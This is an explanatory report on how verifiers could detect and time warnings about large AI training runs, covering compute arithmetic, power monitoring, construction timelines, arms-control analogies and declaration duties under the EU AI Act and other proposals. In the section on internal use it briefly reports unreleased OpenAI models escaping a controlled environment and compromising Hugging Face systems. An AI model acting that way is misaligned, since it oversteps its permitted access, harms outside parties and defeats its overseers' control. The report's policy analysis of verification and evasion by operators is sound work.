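# Declared training runs and in-progress monitoring as warning in AI verification

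## What is a training run, and what would a verifier want to know about it?

A training run is one continuous effort, lasting days to months, to fit an AI model's weights using a set of chips. The weights are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine what the model outputs for a given input. They start random, and training adjusts them until the outputs become useful. Developers of the largest models use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors at once, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city.

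Several proposals for international agreements on AI would cap the size of these runs or attach conditions to them. Such an agreement binds an operator, the company or state that controls the chips, and needs a verifier to check whether the operator follows the rules. The verifier could watch data centres being built, but a new data centre may serve many purposes. It could also test a model after release, but by then the model is already in use. The run itself takes place between these two points. While it is under way, the operator can declare it, a meter can record the electricity it uses, and an inspector can examine saved copies of the unfinished model. These signals help only if they come early enough to act on and are accurate enough to justify acting, and judging that takes some knowledge of how training works.

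### The training step

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Training repeats one short cycle, typically about once a second, for the whole length of the run:

1. Forward pass. The chips push a batch of text through the model layer by layer and produce predictions. Comparing these with the real text gives the loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve.
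2. Backward pass. The chips work back through the layers and calculate, for every weight, which way a small change would move the loss. The results are the gradients.
3. Synchronisation. Different groups of chips have processed different text and so hold different gradients. They exchange and combine them over the network.
4. Weight update. Every weight shifts slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next batch begins.

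To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. *On the Stability of Power Systems with AI Data Centers* (2026) treats this recomputation as a separate mode with its own power draw.

Synchronisation matters most for monitoring. The software makes every chip finish computing before any of them moves on (*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, 2026). One slow chip therefore slows the whole run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists overheating processors and congested network links among the causes of slowdowns that last from tens of seconds to hours.

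The shared rhythm also shows in the cluster's power draw, because computing takes more power than exchanging gradients. Estimates of the drop during the exchange vary widely. Kimpson and colleagues, using figures from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), simulate a fall of about 30% from peak power, excluding the building's constant load. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in fractions of a second.

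The operator periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights partway through training. Meta (2024) explains that regular checkpoints let a run resume after a hardware failure instead of starting again. As a result, any large run leaves a series of snapshots, which a verifier could ask to see.

### From pretraining to release

Pretraining, the first and usually longest phase, trains a model to predict the next token in large amounts of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but follows instructions poorly. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Much of it now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the weight updates favour whatever scored well. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at around 1% of pretraining computation. The largest figure they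 knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. These figures are now out of date because developers have moved much more of their computation into reinforcement learning.

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, without changing its weights. The same chips can do training one week and inference the next, which is a large part of the verifier's difficulty. However, the two workloads differ in timing. A system that serves users adds and drops requests at every step, so Kimpson and colleagues model its power use as irregular fluctuation with no repeating cycle.

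A training run comes fairly late in a longer chain of steps. Manufacturers make the chips, and a company builds a data centre to house them. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. The developer then trains the model, uses it internally for a period, and releases it to customers or the public. Once training ends, the weights exist and people can copy them, so a warning meant to prevent the model from being created has to come before then.

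### Why count computation?

An agreement about dangerous models would ideally refer to what the models can do. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so many proposals rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Training computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

Heim and Koessler make the case for using training computation as a measure of risk. More training computation lowers the loss in a regular pattern known as a scaling law. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, and more capable models can do more harm, whether people misuse them or the models pursue aims that nobody intended. The measure is also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts computation while keeping the same methods gets a weaker model. Each of these relationships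 is approximate, and Heim and Koessler call computation a "very crude proxy" for risk, useful for identifying models that deserve scrutiny but not for deciding what to do about them.

A training run's total compute can be estimated in two ways. The first uses the model's design. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of weights used for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six, because each weight takes about two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model that uses 500 billion weights per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer knows both inputs before the run begins and, as Heim and Koessler point out, has a financial reason to estimate carefully, since a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips.

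The other way is to multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, the time they run, and the fraction of that speed they achieve. In Heim and Koessler's example, a single Nvidia A100, an older chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed. A verifier can do this calculation without seeing the model's design or its training data. If the two methods give very different totals, either the declaration or the metering is wrong.

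### A running example

Take a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 processor. Suppose each has a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the run achieves 40% of that, with the rest lost to synchronisation, memory transfers and interruptions. The cluster then performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

It reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days, and 10²⁶ FLOP after 29 days. It draws about 130 megawatts (MW), assuming 1.3 kilowatts per chip for the processor and its share of servers, networking and cooling. A cluster ten times larger reaches the same totals in a tenth of the time.

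| | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per second achieved | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Power | 130 MW | 1,300 MW |
| Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145 days | 14.5 days |

In September 2024, the smaller of these would have been the largest AI data centre. Epoch AI puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 at 100,000 H100-equivalents that month and finds that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since. Meta's Prometheus site reached about 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI projected 1.1 million for Colossus 2 that July, and in November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still listed Colossus 2 as the largest. The right-hand column is therefore close to the frontier at the end of 2026.

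The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, which matches the bottom row of the table. Epoch AI also estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Larger runs have probably happened already. *My picture of the present in AI*, a speculative discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was among the first models large enough to make use of 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size would occupy the million-chip cluster for 29 days.

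The table assumes a speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is roughly what an H100 manages with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines the H100-equivalent by 8-bit arithmetic, at nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a run that trained in 8-bit throughout could take about half as long as the table shows. The table's power figure is somewhat high for new hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kilowatt each. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, 824 MW before cooling, or about 0.8 kilowatts for each of the roughly one million H100-equivalents projected there by November.

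The example also assumes that one run uses the whole cluster, which is often not the case. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by late 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A run that was once enormous can now be one of many jobs in a single data centre. A run can also span several sites. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network that connects GPUs across several data centres and regions. A verifier who counts buildings will miscount runs in both cases, and should track the chips instead.

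### What the verifier has to find out

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, took a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and adapted it to AI. It begins with a declaration, the operator's statement to the verifier of what a set of chips is doing or will do. That leaves three questions:

1. Does the declaration describe the work truthfully?
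2. Is anything undeclared running on chips that the verifier knows about?
3. Are there chips that the verifier does not know about?

Suppose the operator of the 100,000-chip cluster declares that it is serving customers with an existing model. The declaration is false if those chips are training a new one. It is incomplete if it covers only half the chips and the other half are training. It may also be accurate while the forbidden run happens on another 100,000 chips in an unreported building. Baker and colleagues also include a check on whether truthfully declared work obeys the rules, such as whether a model passed a required safety test, but what this involves depends on the rule.

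An operator who means to cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of discovery. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the chance of detection at the weakest point as the chance for the whole regime. By this reasoning, a regime that catches 99% of false declarations but has a 10% chance of discovering hidden chips has only a 10% chance of detecting a violation. They admit that an operator could get around this by splitting a violation between known and hidden chips and keeping each part under the limit. To address this, they suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

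*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the task for known chips as a form of accounting, in which the operator has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. The example cluster has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 69 million. If the verifier can account for 90% of the month's chip-hours, the remaining 7.2 million could supply about 10²⁵ FLOP. The operator could use them to complete a run at the lower threshold every month, or one at the higher threshold in nearly ten months.

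### Detection, false alarms and warning time

The detection rate is the share of real violations that a test flags. If a test flagged 48 of 50 undeclared runs, its detection rate would be 96%. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted activity that the test wrongly flags. Ten alarms in 1,000 five-minute recordings of honest inference would be a rate of 1%. Neither figure means much alone, since a test can reach any detection rate by flagging nearly everything. Kimpson and colleagues report at least 96% detection at 1% false alarms for a power meter on simulated data centres whose operators did not try to hide their activity.

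A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording would produce about three false alarms a day from one honest site, because a day holds 288 such recordings. That is more than inspectors could sensibly answer. Kimpson and colleagues also give results for a full day of observation, where they hold false alarms to 0.1% per run.

Warning time is the time between a signal reaching the verifier and the event the verifier is trying to prevent. Suppose the rule forbids any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a test needs five days of data to raise an alarm. On the 100,000-chip cluster, the run would cross the threshold on day 29, so the verifier gets 24 days of warning. On the cluster ten times larger, the run would cross it on the third day, two days before the alarm.

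## How much time does a warning leave at each stage, from construction to release?

The warning times calculated above start on the first day of training. A verifier may see signs of a large run much earlier, when a company clears land for a data centre, and will see others much later, when the company publishes the model. The stages in between vary greatly in length, and companies give dates for only some of them.

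### Construction

Epoch AI works out when large data centres were built from satellite images, permits and company statements. The entries for two of the largest sites, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, give these dates:

| | Colossus 2 (Tennessee) | New Carlisle (Indiana) |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | 28 February 2025 | 9 February 2024 |
| First large cluster running | 19 October 2025 (233 days) | 23 June 2025 (500 days) |
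| Size of that cluster | 278,000 H100-equivalents | 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| More than 900 MW for computing equipment | 15 June 2026 (472 days) | 23 March 2026 (773 days) |

Other sites vary even more. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power, including cooling, ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. Some of those figures were forecasts, including the shortest, which was for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expected that site to reach a gigawatt in February 2026, but in April it had only 490 MW for computing, or about 640 MW with cooling. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* cites a reported 122 days for the smaller Colossus 1, which xAI had been told would take two years.

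The opening dates are partly guesswork. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if power or cooling equipment is still missing. Low-resolution images arrive about every three days, but clouds can hide the site, and sharper images come irregularly. A one-month error matters little when land clearing gives most of a year's notice, but once the chips are in place, a month is as long as the whole run to 10²⁶ FLOP on the 100,000-chip cluster.

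The time to full power also overstates the warning time, since training can start on the first cluster while builders work on the rest. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, the first cluster at Colossus 2 would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. A verifier who noticed the land clearing would have had about eight months before a run of that size could finish, and the site reached full power roughly eight months after that.

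Construction shows how much computing capacity a site will have. Epoch AI notes that companies may use these sites to experiment with, train or serve models, and outsiders often do not know who is using the chips. For example, SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, but Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding tools, use it too. Analysts cannot use satellite images to tell a forbidden training run from these other uses.

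### Training

A training run is evidence of use, and frontier runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI estimates from 38 models that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. This growth has an economic limit. A developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so a run that goes on too long will produce a worse model than one that began after it. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months and expects the trend to reach it around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The central estimates imply that a frontier run at the end of 2026 would last a little over seven months, but this is only a rough guide because the interval is so wide.

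How much of a seven-month run is useful warning time depends on the rule. If the agreement forbids runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a run on the million-chip cluster breaks it on the third day, and the remaining months only make the violation larger. If the aim is to stop a particular model from being finished, most of the seven months may be usable. A seven-month run on the whole cluster would use nearly 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for the largest known run. Long runs therefore probably occupy only part of the largest sites, which gives a verifier more days before the run crosses the threshold but also more permitted work to search through.

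The length of post-training is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's trend has no separate figure for it, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes the model's post-training only as "substantial". Post-training may also have no clear end. Anthropic gave staff an early version of Mythos Preview and later replaced it with improved versions, so some training evidently continued while people were using the model.

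Evidence of a training run also doesn't show what the resulting model can do. The developer may find out before anyone else. Anthropic reports that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities in Mythos Preview and led it to add a safety review before internal use. An outside verifier monitoring only power or chip-hours could not have distinguished this run from other large runs.

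### Internal use and release

Epoch AI observes that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its public announcement. During that time the developer tests the model and usually starts using it. Two models from 2026 show how much can happen in this period.

Anthropic made the first version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. On 7 April, after 42 days of internal use, it published the system card and gave a small group of partners access for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the general public, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

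The public got a successor, Claude Fable 5, instead of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, 105 days after staff began using Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was only modestly stronger than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, and safeguards passed such tasks to an older, weaker model. A verifier who waited for the general release of Mythos Preview's cyber abilities would therefore have waited indefinitely.

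Less public information is available about the second case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026) reports that OpenAI pretrained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. If each GPU counted as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, as in the first cluster at Colossus 2, pretraining would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two weeks. On 19 August 2026, *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reported that OpenAI had halted training of its most advanced models for two weeks after finding safety risks in Astra. OpenAI released Astra 15 days later, on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days.

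The internal deployment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no start date, but it shows that OpenAI regarded internal use as dangerous in itself. OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards even inside the company, so OpenAI made the model pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, restricted access for an initial period, and paused work that did not comply. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also encrypted Astra's checkpoints, which makes sense only if the weights are worth stealing before release.

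One reason for this caution was an incident in July 2026, when earlier, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a controlled environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's 24-hour review also did not catch everything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use, partly because long tasks on networked systems are hard to test in advance.

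A developer can also use an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for models that compress two years of AI progress into one. A model could cross that threshold while being used only inside the company. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

If danger begins with internal use, warning time should be measured to that point rather than to release. A verifier who learned of Mythos Preview ten days after staff started using it would have had 32 days of warning before the partner release, but would have been ten days late for the start of internal use. Tests on a finished model are the best evidence of capability, but they come after the weights exist.

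### When is a warning "in time"?

Arms control has a standard for how early a warning must come. In 1988 the US Senate was considering the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which committed the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of ground-launched missiles. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, told senators that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively and deny the other side the benefit of it.

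Under Nitze's test, inspectors can miss minor breaches, such as a few hidden missiles that might break the treaty without changing the military balance. In AI, a training run 1% over the threshold would rarely matter, but one that gave its owner a decisive lead would. Verifiers also fail the test if they detect a violation too late to respond and take away its benefit, however certain the finding.

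Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) set a similar standard for AI in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They want warning signs to be "early", appearing before a country gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage, and "reliable", meaning that a violation is very likely to be detected. They trace the idea to a 1946 American report on the international control of atomic energy. Their definition of reliability covers the detection rate but not false alarms.

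The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) turned the idea into a timetable. Its standard safeguards agreement calls for the "timely detection" of any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. How quickly detection must come depends on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these values:

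| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure oxides or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals govern how often inspectors visit, so inspections are more frequent where the material is closer to a weapon. But the goals do not guarantee a warning before conversion is complete. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the metal parts about three weeks before the one-month deadline. Conversion time excludes transport and assembling the bomb, which gives inspectors some extra time. The risk of being caught soon afterwards is also meant to deter diversion.

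### What is the conversion time of a training run?

For AI, the nearest equivalent of conversion time is the time an operator would need to get from a permitted state to a forbidden model. As with nuclear material, it depends on the starting point. From bare ground at Colossus 2, it was about eight months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A 100,000-chip cluster that is serving customers could switch to training and finish such a run in 29 days, and a million-chip cluster could do so in 2.9 days. An operator with a checkpoint from a run that is 90% complete would need 2.9 days on the smaller cluster or 7 hours on the larger one, and an operator with finished weights would need no time.

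On this reading, the IAEA's method would require inspectors to visit the largest clusters every two or three days. That is impractical, so the verifier would need instruments that record continuously. *How to Catch a GPU* similarly distinguishes checks that detect forbidden work as it runs from audits that detect false declarations afterwards. An audit can deter cheating and justify a penalty, but it happens too late to stop the weights from being created.

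The comparison fails in several ways, most of which make the verifier's task harder. Nuclear conversion times depend on chemistry and metallurgy, so the IAEA can use the same table for decades, but the AI figures shrink as operators add chips and algorithms improve. Epoch AI's central estimate is that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching the performance of a model that takes 29 days to train today would take about 10 days on the same cluster next year and just over 3 days the year after. A threshold fixed in FLOP would therefore miss more of the training runs it was meant to catch each year.

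Diverting plutonium also leaves a more lasting trace than training a model. If 8 kilograms of plutonium disappear from a store, they are still missing at the next inspection. Chips that completed a forbidden run last month are all still in their racks, so counting them won't reveal the run without a record of what they were doing. Inspectors can also seize plutonium and lock it away, whereas seizing one copy of a model's weights does nothing about the others.

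The dangerous quantity is also less certain for AI than for nuclear material. A bomb needs a minimum mass of material, which the IAEA's significant quantities approximate. Training compute of 10²⁶ FLOP marks no comparable change in a model. The dangerous capability may appear earlier, later or only after post-training, so the parties have to agree on which event they are trying to prevent before anyone can judge whether a warning came in time.

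### The margin

Once they have chosen the event, the calculation is short:

**usable margin = time left until the dangerous event − (detection + confirmation + decision + response)**

The time left is the period from when the activity becomes observable to the event, minus four delays. The first is detection, the time before a signal reaches the verifier, and subtracting it alone gives the warning time defined earlier. The others are the time the verifier needs to confirm that the signal is real, the time governments or an international body need to decide what to do, and the time the response needs to take effect. If the result is negative, the event happens before the response takes effect.

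Suppose detection takes 5 days, confirmation 7, decision 5 and response 3, for a total of 20. These are round numbers for illustration:

| Event to prevent | Time left from the start of training | Usable margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents | 29 days | 9 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP on 1,000,000 H100-equivalents | 2.9 days | −17 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP on 1,000,000 H100-equivalents | 29 days | 9 days |

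On the larger cluster, even instant detection would leave a margin of −12 days in the second row, because the other three delays add up to 15 days. To make the margin positive, the parties would have to confirm and decide faster, or agree in advance that certain signals trigger an automatic pause.

Construction would offer a far better margin only if the agreement limited the data centre itself or obliged the operator to declare its plans before the run begins. At Colossus 2, about 243 days separate land clearing from the earliest possible end of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. If the agreement forbids only the run, the verifier cannot confirm a violation until training starts, on day 233 at the earliest. That leaves ten days, so the same 20 days of delay produce a margin of −10 days.

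## What do developers have to declare about a training run, and when?

A developer knows about its own training run long before an outsider could detect it. If the developer has to tell the verifier before the run begins, the verifier loses no time detecting it and can start checking before the chips are switched to the run. Later notice reduces or eliminates that advantage. Existing laws and proposals set very different deadlines. Among the main European and American laws, only the EU AI Act requires notice of a model that may still be in training, and no international agreement in force does so.

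### Before and during the run

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets the earliest deadline. MIRI is an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). *Article IV* of the draft sets no requirements for runs below 10²² FLOP, requires a report on runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and bans larger ones. It also bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP.

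The country where the run will take place must report it in advance to an international agency. The report must include all the training code and an estimate of the total computation, and agency staff get supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead, although the agency can extend its review repeatedly, subject to appeal. The agency also approves a set of small changes to the training procedure in advance, and must be told during the run about each one the developer makes. It can also ask for checkpoints and order a pause.

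In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain why MIRI set the thresholds so low. Nobody knows how large a run must be to produce dangerous capabilities, and they consider a threshold that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They also expect better algorithms and data to make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP more productive by the time a treaty takes effect. Two models they describe as near the frontier in 2025 already used more training compute than the ban would allow: DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP).

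Only advance notice can work with thresholds this low, because the 100,000-chip cluster reaches 10²² FLOP in about four minutes and 10²⁴ in seven hours. The duty would also apply to many developers besides the frontier companies, since ten H100-equivalents produce 10²² FLOP in 29 days. University groups and startups would have to wait for permission, possibly for a month or longer, before starting fairly ordinary work. The draft allows exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, but each needs a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council.

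The United States once came close to requiring advance notice at a much higher threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report ongoing or planned training of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. For models that learn mainly from biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. Companies also had to describe how they protected the training process and the weights, and to share the results of safety tests. Separately, anyone with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and total capacity. The example cluster of 100,000 chips has exactly that theoretical maximum.

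In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. A company would have had to tell the department whether it had carried out a run above 10²⁶ FLOP or planned to do so within six months. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never adopted the rule.

The proposal would have given months of notice for a run that a company planned well ahead. But a company that decided on a 29-day run just after filing could have started and finished it before the next report was due. Companies rarely plan their largest runs that quickly, but one trying to avoid detection might.

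### On crossing a threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe this as a risk, specific to the most advanced models, that can have a significant impact on the EU market. The company developing such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

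The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, as a later update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes, but the consolidated text marks no change to this article.

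According to the law's preamble, in a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, companies can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, because training takes considerable planning and they allocate computing resources in advance. The duty to notify can therefore arise before training ends. The Commission's draft guidelines of April 2025 went further. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* (2025), companies were expected to estimate the computation before pretraining and to notify the Commission if the estimate exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reads the duty as requiring notice before training whenever a company can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold. This reading is somewhat stricter than the article itself, which allows two weeks from the moment the company knows.

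The trade publication PPC Land reports that the notice must contain the estimated computation and the method used to estimate it. The company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission learns of an undeclared model, it can itself designate the model as posing systemic risk.

A developer that intends to keep a model in-house could argue that no notice is due until it decides to sell access, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That would be a serious gap, given that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

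The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce it only on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent companies their first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### At release

Two American state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither requires a developer to announce a training run. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes safety frameworks and system cards as requirements under both laws. In California, the report on a new model is due by the time the developer deploys it.

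SB 53 does require some reporting before release. Large developers (more than $500 million in annual revenue) must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Such a summary could alert the state to a dangerous unreleased model, but only after its weights exist.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a stronger set of rules in June, mainly for the federal government to adopt. They would cover companies that develop models above 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies' main duties would be to publish a system card when a significantly more capable model becomes generally available, and a risk report at least every six months. The proposal also includes outside evaluators and possible powers to block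 deployments, but it doesn't require companies to give notice of a training run.

These deadlines come very late for a verifier. As written, the system card duty would not have applied to Mythos Preview, which had no general release. The six-monthly report would have had to cover it, but six 29-day runs could fit between two reports. Anthropic's approach suits a government that wants to control how companies deploy models, but it would do little for an agreement meant to stop models from being trained.

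In the most recent federal step, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. None of its reported commitments concerns declaring training runs either. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, develop internal controls, and try to keep their systems from hacking others. The auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended.

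The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the state laws may also be too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post from 5 December 2026, relayed a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, and often considerably less. A reply added that the statement concerned most of the Claude models released that year and did not rule out that Mythos had used more. Even so, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss most new models from a leading developer.

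### When would the notice arrive?

Suppose a company starts a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the 100,000-chip cluster and notifies the Commission only after crossing 10²⁵. It crosses on day 3, so the notice can arrive as late as day 17. The run is then 58% complete and has 12 days left. Confirmation, decision and response took 15 days in the earlier illustration, which leaves a margin of −3 days. The result depends heavily on the size of the cluster:

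| Run | Crosses 10²⁵ FLOP | Latest notice | Run ends | Time left at notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents | Day 2.9 | Day 17 | Day 29 | 12 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 | Day 2.9 | Day 17 | Day 145 | 128 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP on 1,000,000 | 7 hours | Day 14.3 | Day 2.9 | None (11 days late) |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 1,000,000 | 7 hours | Day 14.3 | Day 14.5 | 4 hours |
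| 10²⁷ FLOP on 1,000,000 | 7 hours | Day 14.3 | Day 29 | 15 days |

On the larger cluster, a run the size of the largest known one would end about four hours after the deadline. The two-week period made more sense when a frontier run lasted months and took up most of a developer's chips.

The result can be very different if the duty to notify starts with the planned budget. If the company settles on 10²⁶ FLOP 60 days before the run, it knows from that day that it will cross 10²⁵. The notice is due 46 days before training starts and 75 days before it ends. The same 15 days of delay then leave a margin of 60 days. Moving the work to the million-chip cluster would shorten the run by 26 days and still leave a margin of 34 days.

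The benefit depends on when the company makes its decision. If it settles the budget on the first day of training, the notice is due on day 14, only three days earlier than under the crossing rule. For the 2.9-day run on the larger cluster, that would still be 11 days after training ended. An outsider would also struggle to prove what a company knew and when. A company could plan a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on paper, let it continue past the threshold, and claim to have changed its mind because the results looked promising.

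Requiring the notice before the run starts, as MIRI proposes, removes the two-week grace period. The parties could then treat the declared budget as a limit and require a developer to file a revised notice before exceeding it. A developer who exceeded the budget without one and explained that the results were promising would be admitting a violation. This rule would also burden honest developers, who sometimes extend a run for good reasons, so the agency would need a quick way to approve small extensions.

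### What should a declaration contain?

An estimate of total computation tells the verifier whether a rule applies, but gives little help in finding or checking the run. A more useful declaration for the 29-day example might look like this:

| Item | Example | Use to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 H100-equivalents, with serial numbers | Match the job to an inventory |
| Location | Named buildings at one site | Decide where to meter or inspect |
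| Planned computation | 10²⁶ FLOP, from 500 billion weights per token and 33 trillion tokens | Compare with the chips' capacity |
| Start and end dates | 1 March to 30 March | Spot work outside the declared period |
| Purpose | Pretraining a language model | Determine which limits apply |
| Checkpoint schedule | One saved copy a day | Request copies from chosen dates |
| Cryptographic commitment | A digital fingerprint of the code, settings and list of data | Detect later changes to these files |

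The items are more useful together than separately because the verifier can check them against each other. In this example, the dates match the planned computation. If the operator had declared the same run with an end date of 30 April, about half of the cluster's capacity would be unexplained. The extra month might reflect cautious planning, allow for breakdowns or leave room for a second run, but the verifier would at least know to ask about it.

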